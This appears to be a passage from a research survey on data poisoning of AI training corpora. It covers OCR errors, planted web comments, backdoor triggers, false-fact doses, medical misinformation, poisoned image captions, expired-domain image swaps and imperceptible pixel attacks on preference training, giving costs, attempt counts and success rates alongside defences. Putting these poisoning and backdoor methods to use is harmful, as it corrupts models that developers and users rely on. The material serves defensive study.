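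They also found errors that none of their rules could catch, in which OCR had changed one valid word into another. In their example, நாடியும் became தாடியும், a change to the first letter that can turn "pulse" into "beard". OCR made a similar error with a date in the Polish corpus, misreading 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopaedia. Kocur noticed such dates only because the corpus was supposed to end in 1918. In a corpus without that cutoff, 1989 would not stand out, and a model could learn that a medieval event happened that year.

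Stricter filters discard good text. In the earlier Tamil project, a single rule caused about half of all rejections, and 37 of the 41 rejected passages that reviewers read were usable. In the Polish corpus, dropping every document in which the detectors flagged more than 5% of words would remove 2.1% of the scanned text, while a limit of 3% would remove 13.3%. Neither limit would test whether the text is true. These filters check whether text is in the right language and roughly whether it reads like prose, but they have no reference for checking a claim about blood-pressure tablets.

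### Checking one transcriber against another

Gardella and colleagues suggest combining several OCR systems, because traditional programs and vision-language models seem to fail in different places, but they say this needs more experiments. A developer could transcribe each page twice, align the two texts and flag the differences. This looks well suited to catching invented text, such as a name that a vision-language model adds to a list and Tesseract doesn't. Comparing two vision-language models could also reveal invented text, since they produced different words on the unreadable microfilm.

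How well this works depends on the accuracy of the weaker transcriber. On the clean English pages in FaithC4, Tesseract got 0.31% of words wrong and olmOCR-2-7B got 0.25%. On a page of about 600 words, the two would differ on about three words at most, few enough for a person to check. On the Uruguayan microfilm, docTR's median word error rate was 25%. Even a perfect second transcription would differ from it on about a quarter of the words on a typical page, and an invented name would be hard to spot among so many differences. The comparison is therefore least useful on damaged pages, where models are most likely to invent text.

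The second reading also costs money. Poznanski and colleagues put the price of transcription with GPT-4o at more than $6,240 per million pages. The Tamil team used Tesseract to transcribe 625,048 pages for their first model, and reading those again with GPT-4o would have cost about $3,900. Their entire project, including the training of both models, cost about $13,900. A free program such as Tesseract would still need computing time, and someone must write a rule for resolving differences between the readings. Discarding every passage where they differ would lose good text, and no one could check all those passages by hand in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

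A cheaper option is to rerun OCR on only the worst pages. Kumaresan and colleagues picked 358 damaged library books and sent their 59,841 pages to a different OCR service. On damaged scans, the service's output had a mean garble score of 0.23, against 0.91 for the text already in the corpus. The new text was more legible, but choosing pages by how garbled their text is would miss those where a model had written fluent nonsense.

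If both transcribers read the clinic notice correctly, their transcripts will match, including any false statements in the notice. Comparing the transcripts can therefore catch only falsehoods that one transcriber introduced.

### Recording where text came from

A developer can also label transcribed text. A useful label would include the original file's address, the page number, the transcriber's name and version, and any quality score. Published corpora already include some of this information. Common Corpus records the licence and language of each document, and the source address for the vast majority. Kocur released a ledger of which institution digitised each document, along with the error detectors' scores, so that users can set their own threshold.

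Labeling transcribed text with the version of the transcriber that produced it makes repairs much easier. If a developer learns that one version produces text for blank pages, as olmOCR 2 did during development, they can find everything that version produced and transcribe it again. Labels would also make it easy to leave out the transcribed pages when training a comparison model.

Developers can use the same information to give scans less influence. The Tamil team repeated carefully chosen sources up to four times during training, but used OCR output only about once. For the earlier model, they stopped using scans for evaluation passages and for examples that taught it to quote a text word for word. However, much of the printed Tamil available to them existed only as scans, so a developer who distrusts transcribed text too much will end up with a model that has read many web pages and few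 books.

The label takes up little space, but checking it against the original requires the page images, which take up far more. The label also has to be precise, because a false claim may be one line in a picture on page 40, and most labels apply to a whole document. Li and colleagues note that plain-text output from transcription models generally doesn't record which part of the image each passage came from. Systems that first divide the page into regions can keep each region's coordinates, but this adds a processing stage that may miss a region.

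Origin labels can also be wrong. Kocur checked almost 4,000 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries against the Internet Archive's records. Thirteen were scans from the Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The corpus was meant to stop at 1918, but the date field had flagged none of these scans.

Even an accurate label doesn't show whether a claim is true. A developer might learn from it that the celery-seed sentence came from a picture in a leaflet, which is a reason to check the claim, but somebody would still have to check it. The model can use the label only if the developer includes it in the training text, not just in a separate field. The label is also lost when somebody copies the sentence into a forum post.

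## How much planted web content reaches a training corpus

Most documents in a large training corpus come from the web. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and some of its pages let any visitor add text. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how much planted text would get from such pages into a corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

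P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can put text on the page. P(captured) is the chance that software then extracts this text from the page, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted text passes the developer's filters. Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous stage, so the calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent.

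### Comments on ordinary pages

Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming anyone, they edited saved copies of pages instead of posting on real sites. They replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the edited pages through the text extractor and filters that Dolma 3 uses.

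| Stage | Share that passes | Pages remaining per million crawled |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | About 24,400 |
| Rule-based filter | 28.8% | About 7,040 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | About 2,840 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | About 1,340 |

The rule-based filter checks web addresses and symbols as well as length and repetition, and the quality filter's threshold depends on the page's topic. Together the three filters pass 5.5% of pages, which gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

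These filters judge whole pages. A 37-word comment under a long travel article barely changes the page's length, language or quality score, so whether the comment gets through depends mostly on the article. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. In one simulation, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score about 300 times the threshold. Having GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve their survival. Removing duplicate documents also made no difference, presumably because pages that share a comment still contain different articles.

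The 0.13% is a chance per crawled page, not a poison rate. Planted comments would reach 0.13% only if somebody posted one on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. Graf and colleagues point out that the figure exceeds Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents.

For a smaller campaign, the estimate is more useful for calculating how many attempts an attacker would need. Getting *n* poisoned pages into the corpus takes about *n*/*p* attempts, where *p* is the chance of inclusion. At 0.13%, getting 250 pages in would take about 186,000 attempts, most of which would fail because the page has no comments. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of inclusion is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055), so roughly 6,300 posted comments would be enough.

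Other assumptions make the estimate too high. P(injectable) counts pages that show comments, many of which don't accept them from anonymous visitors. In a separate count of comment platforms, Graf and colleagues found forms that required no account on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some comments before a crawler arrived, which a simulation on saved pages can't measure. The team successfully posted comments to its own test installations of WordPress, the most common platform, but nobody was moderating those sites.

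The other probabilities come from one open pipeline. Companies that keep their pipelines secret may crawl different pages and discard more or fewer of them, so the figure for a commercial model could be higher or lower. A Tamil or Polish corpus would need its own estimate, because the open pipeline's filters select English text. Graf and colleagues suspect that languages with little web text are more exposed, since a campaign can more easily produce a large share of that text.

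### Why advertisements fail

Advertisers also put content on pages they don't own, through automated auctions that place their ads on thousands of sites without each owner's approval. HalfLife puts the chance that content planted this way reaches a training corpus at practically zero.

Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any script runs. At that point an ad slot is usually an empty box with a script that auctions the slot when a reader opens the page. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 saved pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and 0.15% were image banners without readable text. They found no text ads, and nearly all of the remaining slots couldn't be classified.

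They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser that ran the scripts. Most slots filled, but 75.9% held a frame from another website, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text on the page itself. The researchers read that text and found nothing from an advertiser. About two thirds of it was topic links that Google generates for unsold slots, and the rest was stray code.

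P(captured) is therefore about zero for automated ads, and buying more of them wouldn't help, because the product stays near zero. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page as ordinary text.

### Text in pictures on web pages

Graf and colleagues didn't test pictures, so this is an inference from their results. A saved page holds only the image address of the fake clinic notice, so software that converts the page to plain text can't extract the notice's wording. The notice should therefore be lost at the same stage as an ad, however many people post it. The corpus would get the paragraphs around the picture but not the claim in it.

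Words in an image can reach a training corpus through a caption or comment that quotes them. An extractor can also keep the image's alt text, the description for blind readers, because it is in the page's code. Otherwise, the developer has to download the image and transcribe it.

Transcription adds another factor to the product. Suppose that a developer downloads and correctly transcribes 2% of the images that contain words. This value is hypothetical, as is the assumption that the notice otherwise fares as well as a typed comment. Then

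P(include) = 0.034 × 0.02 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.000027,

or 0.0027%, which is one fiftieth of the figure for a comment. Getting 250 copies into the corpus would take about 9.3 million attempts instead of 186,000. If the developer transcribed every image perfectly, the picture would do as well as typed text. A developer who transcribes a whole collection of PDFs comes close to that, so the notice probably has a better chance in a PDF leaflet than on a web page.

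Someone who wanted to poison a text corpus would have little reason to use a picture, because a text extractor would miss the claim that readers see. NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, describes nearly the opposite technique in its account of a poisoning study. Its researchers showed how invisible HTML code could hide fake articles from a site's readers while leaving them for a crawler to collect. False text in pictures is more likely to reach a text corpus by accident, when people quote a meme made to fool other people.

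### How many poisoned documents are enough

The target of 250 comes from a backdoor experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

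Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

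Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They also planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether any backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

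This dose may not be enough for a false fact. A trigger is usually a string that almost never appears in clean text, so nearly everything the model learns about what follows it comes from the poison, however much clean text is added. The celery-seed claim has to compete with everything else in the corpus about blood-pressure tablets, and a larger corpus will contain more of it. If what the model learns depends on how often each claim appears, a fixed number of false copies will have less effect as the corpus grows.

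*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models resolved conflicts between claims by how often each appeared, and other work in which models favoured sources that looked trustworthy. In the paper's own experiments, however, attributing a false claim to real institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference to whether a model adopted it.

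Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, that treated a false statement as true. The models typically began to answer in line with the statement between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, plausible falsehoods scored high on direct questions, while scores for obvious ones, such as a false law of gravity, kept improving with more documents. For plausible falsehoods, repeating a much smaller set of distinct documents worked nearly as well. This is relevant to screenshots, because every copy of a picture contains the same words.

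Later researchers have used doses of this size. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 comparison models on one false fact each and generated 10,000 documents per fact. The 10,000 figure is not a measured minimum.

Neither study shows how many documents it would take to teach a model a false fact during pretraining. Slocum and colleagues mixed their false documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, a higher concentration than any poisoner could achieve on the open web. But their models had already learned the true version, whereas a model in pretraining would be exposed to both versions as it learned.

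### Medical falsehoods in a public corpus

A study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University is closer to the case of the clinic notice. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, describes the study as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a public corpus. NYU Langone's account also lists GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets, but the researchers had no access to either model's training data. Their experiment used models trained on altered copies of the Pile.

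According to TechSpot, the researchers picked 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. The resulting models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

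The researchers then lowered the poisoned share of the training data to 0.001%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information, which is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, reports that inaccurate responses were about 5% more likely than with a clean model, with a P value of 0.038. This is a modest effect, and the P value is not far below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Carew also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

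The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. TechSpot reports that neither better prompts nor instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning, removed the effect.

The team estimated that an attack on LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 false articles costing less than $100 to generate. This assumes that the poison must remain 0.001% of the corpus, or 20 million tokens in articles of 500 tokens each. Souly and colleagues found that the poison's share of the corpus hardly matters for triggers. If the same is true of false facts, 40,000 articles would be far more than necessary. If true statements in the corpus counteract false ones, the number needed is more likely to grow with the corpus. Planting the same false fact in corpora of very different sizes would settle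 the question, but none of these studies did so.

The choice of dose makes a large difference to the effort involved:

| Copies wanted in the corpus | Where the number comes from | Attempts with typed comments (0.13%) | Attempts with pictures (hypothetical 2% transcribed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Backdoor with a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | About 186,000 | About 9.3 million |
| 10,000 | One false fact, by fine-tuning (Sutradhar and Roger) | About 7.4 million | About 370 million |
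| 40,000 | Medical falsehoods, estimated for LLaMA 2 (TechSpot) | About 30 million | About 1.5 billion |

Even these figures may be too low, because a comment is much shorter than the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues use 250 to judge whether comments are a practical route, but 250 short comments may not have the effect of 250 long documents. In their own training runs, which planted preferences between brands, they set the dose as a share of tokens rather than as a number of documents.

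### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this rewriting. They took pages that had passed the quality filters, inserted different kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Each test used 257 to 310 pages.

| Planted content | Still present after rewriting |
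|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer: its content | 70.0% |
| A harmful answer: its trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting almost eliminated the kind of gibberish attack that needed only 250 documents, because random characters have no meaning to paraphrase. It kept about two thirds of the belief claims, which were fluent sentences that could be paraphrased. If the developer rewrote every page, the estimate for a typed belief claim would therefore fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

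The claims in this test were matters of opinion, such as whether one carmaker is better than another. A rewriter might be more likely to drop or correct a medical error, but the study doesn't test that. Paraphrasing each page several times could even help a false claim, because it adds some variety to the training documents. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents made models apply a false fact more widely, although variety had little effect on answers to direct questions.

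### Proposed defences

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences but don't measure how well any of them works. The most direct is comment-aware extraction, in which software separates comments from the main text so that the developer can drop them or filter them more strictly. A planted comment could then no longer pass a filter because the article above it is good. The developer would also lose useful comments, including those that correct mistakes in the article. The method doesn't remove false text posted by the page's owner. If a developer also transcribed pictures, the software would need to record which ones came from comments, or a screenshot posted in a comment would be treated as part of the article.

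Provenance-aware filtering gives less weight to pages where people can post without an account, or flags them for checking. By the study's counts, such pages make up under 1% of the crawl (23% of 3.4%), so this would affect little text. However, a determined poisoner could register accounts on other sites. Another proposal is to compare saved copies of a page from different dates and flag user comments added in between. Honest comments are added between crawls too, so this could only select pages for closer inspection.

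Site owners can reduce the amount of planted text by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress appears on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there could protect many sites at once. These measures wouldn't stop someone from putting the clinic notice on their own site.

Alber and colleagues check the model's answers instead. Their software picks out medical terms in an answer and checks the claimed relationships between them against a knowledge graph, a database of established links between, for example, drugs and diseases. NYU Langone reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in a simulation. A hospital would also need to know how often it rejects correct answers, since a checker that flagged every answer would catch 100% of the harmful content. Because the software looks only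 at answers, it could catch the celery-seed claim whether the model learned it from a typed comment or a transcribed picture, if the database covers celery seed.

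## Image–caption datasets and poisoned picture–text pairs

Developers who train a model on picture–caption pairs need the pictures that a text extractor drops, and they usually take the captions from alt text. The German non-profit LAION built LAION-5B, one of the largest public datasets, from such pairs. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION took image addresses and alt text from Common Crawl, then used the CLIP model to score how well each caption fitted its picture. The dataset has 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion whose language was not identified.

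### Contrastive training

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that does the same for a caption. Training rewards high similarity between the two lists when the picture and caption match and penalises it when they don't (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *ToxicTextCLIP*). Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

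Take a batch of three pairs, one of which is the fake clinic notice about celery-seed tea. Early in training the similarities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | "Clinic notice about herbal tea" | "Dog on a beach" | "Blue teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the notice | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Photograph of a teapot | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

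The matching pairs are on the diagonal. For each picture *i*, the training software turns the similarities in its row into probabilities,

p(j | i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ),

and the loss for that picture is −log p(i | i). The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest similarity. With τ = 0.1, the notice has a 59% probability of going with its own caption and a 36% probability of going with the teapot's. The software adjusts both encoders to raise the 0.30 and lower the other two numbers in the row. If they became 0.40, 0.00 and 0.15, the right caption would have a probability of 91%. The same calculation runs down each column, from caption to pictures. Real batches contain hundreds or thousands of pairs.

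CLIP only scores how well a picture and a text match, so it can't state that the tea replaces the tablets. But developers build its image encoder into vision-language models that can write text, and they use its scores to decide which pairs enter other datasets.

Contrastive training also allows a shortcut. Suppose the notice's caption were "Celery-seed tea replaces blood-pressure tablets", exactly as in the picture. Probably no other caption in the batch mentions celery seed, so an encoder can pick the right one by matching letters in the pixels to letters in the caption, without having learned anything about clinics, tea or tablets.

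### Captions that copy the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common this shortcut is in LAION's captions. They ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, and compared the words it found with the captions. About 55% of the images contained text. In 33% of all pairs, at least one word appeared in both the picture and the caption, which the researchers call a "parrot caption". The paper's introduction gives the share as over 90%, but its own counts don't support that figure. The pictures included posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and slides.

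The paper's best-known figure is that about 30% of caption words also appear in the image. This includes near-matches, to allow for text-recognition errors; 15% match exactly.

Some of this overlap is natural, since a good caption for a book cover includes the title. LAION's filter probably added more, because it discarded pairs with a CLIP score below 0.28, and CLIP gives high scores to pictures that contain words from their captions. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from pictures and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. It fell only to 0.326 when they erased similar areas chosen without regard to the picture's text.

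LAION's developers wanted their filter to keep captions that describe the picture, but it also favours captions that quote text in the picture. If a screenshot reads "Celery-seed tea replaces blood-pressure tablets", a caption repeating that false claim would probably score better than "Clinic notice about herbal tea" and so be more likely to pass.

Conceptual 12M, which was built with fixed selection rules instead of CLIP, has less overlap between its captions and the text in its images. Lin and colleagues found text in 37% of its images, and 17% of its caption words also appeared in the picture, counting near-matches. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so CLIP filtering may not explain the whole gap.

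To find out how such captions affect a model, the researchers trained small CLIP models on different samples of 3 million pairs from LAION-2B. They then tested the models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs labeled by the object each one shows.

| Training sample | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 13.1% |
| No text in any picture | 16.2% |
| Text in every picture, but no words shared with the caption | 13.2% |
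| At least 30% of caption words in the picture | 2.9% |
| All caption words in the picture | 1.3% |

Text in the pictures did little harm unless the captions repeated it. Models trained on these "parrot captions" became good at matching a caption to a picture containing the same words but poor at recognising objects. Captions made up entirely of words from the picture also tend to be short, which may explain some of the poor object recognition.

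CLIP models' preference for visible words may also grow from one model to the next. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to help select its image–caption pairs. OpenCLIP, an open version trained on those pairs, matched words to plain pictures of the same words more strongly than OpenAI's CLIP did. If developers used OpenCLIP to filter the next dataset, they might admit even more parrot captions, which repeat text visible in the image.

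### Removing text-bearing pictures or transcribing them

Lin and colleagues removed every image in which their software detected text. After further filtering for quality and duplicates, they had 107 million image–caption pairs. A CLIP model trained on these reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million pairs. But the new model responded far less to words in pictures.

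This filter would remove the clinic notice and its caption, unless the software failed to detect the text. But it would also remove road signs, medicine labels and charts, which a model needs to learn to read. The researchers saw this drawback when they trained BLIP, a model that can write captions and answer questions. BLIP's accuracy on questions that require reading was 19.1% when every training picture contained text and 13.7% when none did. Its accuracy on general questions about photographs was lower with text in every picture (68.9%) than with text in none (71.2%).

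T-MARS, a 2023 method by Maini and colleagues, removes fewer pictures. It masks the text in each picture, scores the pair again with CLIP and keeps it if the rest of the picture still fits the caption. A photograph of a jar with "celery seed" on its label could pass, because the jar and the seeds remain. Masking a screenshot of the notice would leave little except its background. Lin and colleagues report that Maini's team examined 500 LAION samples by hand and found a strong match between the image's text and its caption in about 40%.

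Other developers add the text in an image to its caption. For BLIP3-OCR-200M, a 2024 dataset of about 200 million images, Salesforce ran OCR on the images and put the words it found into the captions. The model then receives the full claim as text, even if the web author's caption was only "Clinic notice about herbal tea". OCR also introduces the same kinds of transcription errors that affect PDFs. If a developer replaced the original caption instead of adding to it, a warning such as "Fake clinic notice, do not share" would be lost.

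A developer can also have a model write a new caption. Depending on the captioning model and its instructions, the caption may quote the false sentence, describe "a notice with printed text" or say that the notice contains a medical claim. A caption that attributes the claim to the notice is the most useful for training, because it trains a model to read the picture without presenting the claim as true.

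### When a picture's address changes hands

LAION-5B is a list of captions and image addresses without the pictures themselves, which would take up several hundred terabytes and are in many cases under copyright. Anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures, perhaps years after LAION scored them, and by then an address may lead to a different picture.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone else can register the name and choose what every image address on the site returns. The captions don't change because they are in the published list. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, since the people who compiled the dataset and the people who download it get different pictures.

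"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports the prices of expired domains in ten datasets. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share would have been at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images. Even on the day of COYO-700M's release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains available for less than $1,000, because the developers had taken nearly a year to collect the images.

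The team later added three datasets published after the first version of the paper, and at least 0.01% of each could be bought within the same budget. These figures are about three years old. Prices have probably changed since then and more domains will have expired, so the figures are a poor guide to what an attack would cost today.

Buying a domain affects only later downloads of the dataset. To count these, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests for the missing pictures, returning an error each time. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

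The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) and keeping the original captions. A CLIP model trained on this copy put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of trials. In a separate test, the attack made an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both tests changed how a model classified a picture rather than what it stated as fact.

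The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the method. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed at least slightly since the dataset's release the previous November. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found none that looked malicious. A small attack would be easy to miss among so many harmless changes.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a more open attempt to poison image datasets. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released, artists on the portfolio site ArtStation uploaded pictures of the words "NoAI" to taint future training data. The text was a protest rather than a false claim. Filtering out pictures that contain text would have removed most of these uploads.

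### Checking that a picture hasn't changed

Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash with each picture's address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's exact contents, so a downloader can recalculate it and discard any picture that has changed. After the team contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes, and the researchers added optional hash checking to the most popular download program.

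The hash check also rejects pictures that a website has resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash.

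A matching hash shows only that the picture hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded the hash. If the clinic notice was already at that address by then, it will pass the check every time. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trusting a picture–caption pair only if it appears on many websites. That would make attacks through expired domains expensive, but a false screenshot that had gone viral would pass easily.

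Hashes can also help remove pictures already identified as bad. LAION made Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, by working with child-protection organisations to compare the dataset with hashes of known illegal images and web addresses. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence* reports that this removed 2,236 links and left about 5.5 billion pairs. Fact-checkers could in principle supply a similar list of known hoaxes, but people crop and recompress screenshots as they share them, and each new version would need its own exact hash.

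### Poisoned captions

Someone who publishes a web page controls both the picture and its caption. Most published attacks on picture–text training use this control to change which words go with which picture. Researchers have seldom put a false sentence in the picture and tested whether the model learns it.

Carlini and Terzis carried out an early attack of this kind in 2021. They paired chosen pictures with captions from an unrelated category so that CLIP would misclassify those pictures after training. They also tested a backdoor triggered by a small visual patch. The attacks worked on models trained on 3 million pairs, often with only 0.01% of the data poisoned. In 2023, Yang and colleagues extended the attack from single pictures to whole categories.

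Yao and colleagues developed ToxicTextCLIP to produce more effective poisoned captions. A caption borrowed from another category often mentions a background that doesn't suit its new use, which weakens the false association. ToxicTextCLIP selects captions with more suitable backgrounds and generates further variations. The researchers trained CLIP models on a million image–caption pairs and tried to make them misclassify 24 chosen pictures. They used 35 poisoned captions for each picture, or 840 in total, which is about 0.08% of the training data.

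On pairs from Conceptual Captions 3M, the attack succeeded for 23 of 24 pictures (95.8%), compared with 15 for the method from Yang and colleagues. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 33.4% to 32.2%. However, the models were weak, trained on 1/400 as many pairs as OpenAI's CLIP, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

The team also planted backdoors in image search. With 100 poisoned pairs in the training data, the model ranked a picture of a boat first in 92.7% of unrelated searches when a trigger word was added, compared with 0.4% for a clean model. With a trigger sentence, the rate was 98.7%.

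They then tested three defences. RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions during training and matches each picture to the most similar caption in the pool, which may not be its own. SafeCLIP estimates which pairs are safe and filters out the others during training. CleanCLIP trains the finished model further on clean pairs.

| Defence | Chosen pictures misclassified | Trigger word works | Trigger sentence works |
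|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| RoCLIP | 70.8% | 48.2% | 91.2% |
| CleanCLIP | 75.0% | 90.7% | 86.6% |
| SafeCLIP | 64.2% | 29.7% | 61.0% |

SafeCLIP cut the trigger word's success by about two thirds, so the paper's description of its attacks as "bypassing" all three defenses is too strong. CleanCLIP's result is the most relevant to how long poisoning lasts. After ten training passes through 100,000 clean pairs, the model still misclassified 18 of the 24 pictures.

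Yao and colleagues suggest two further defences, which they haven't tested. A language model could look for inconsistencies in captions, or software could check whether each picture supports its caption. The second check might catch a boat caption on a photograph of a dog, but it would pass a caption that quoted the clinic notice, because the quoted words are in the picture.

### Poisoned pictures with correct captions

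An attacker can also leave the text accurate and alter the picture in ways people don't notice. Shadowcast (Xu et al., 2024) does this to attack the fine-tuning of vision-language models. Each poisoned picture appears to match its text, but small pixel changes make the image encoder encode it like a picture of something else.

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes two of Shadowcast's tasks. One is a misidentification attack meant to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The other is meant to make the model give persuasive but misleading answers that present junk food as healthy. The junk-food task is closer to the celery-seed claim because its output is false health advice, but the attack links that advice to pictures of food and doesn't rely on a false sentence printed in them.

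Jian and Yang attack a later stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). Here each training example has a picture, a question, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss is

L = −log σ(βm), where m = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)].

π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

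In a poisoned example, the picture shows Biden, the preferred answer names Biden and the rejected answer names Trump. A human reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. The attacker alters each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, choosing changes that, during training, push the model towards answering "Biden" for pictures of Trump as well. The attacker does not need to alter the pictures that users later upload.

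The clean training set had 12,283 examples, so a poison rate of 2% is about 246. The researchers tested each attack on 200 new pictures for the first three tasks in the table:

| False answer | Model | Poison rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | Qwen3-VL-2B | 2% | 79.8% |
| A red car is blue | Qwen3-VL-2B | 5% | 66.5% |
| A red traffic light is green | Qwen3-VL-2B | 2% | 98.0% |
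| Junk food is healthy | Qwen3-VL-2B | 2% | 97.0% |
| Junk food is healthy | Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% | 87.0% |
| Junk food is healthy | InternVL3.5-8B | 2% | 48.5% |

Training without altered pictures gave attack success rates of 0% to 1% on the first three tasks, and random pixel changes gave at most 2.5%, so the specially chosen changes caused the false answers. The attack did about as well as swapping the preferred and rejected answers, a change a reviewer could spot. The poisoned model still answered correctly for most pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights.

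These results assume that the attacker has the exact model the victim will train. When the researchers reused pictures made for Qwen3-VL-2B to poison three other models, the success rate ranged from 12.5% to 59.0%. The attack is a risk for a developer who starts from a popular open model and accepts preference data from outsiders, but the risk is much smaller if the attacker has to guess the model.

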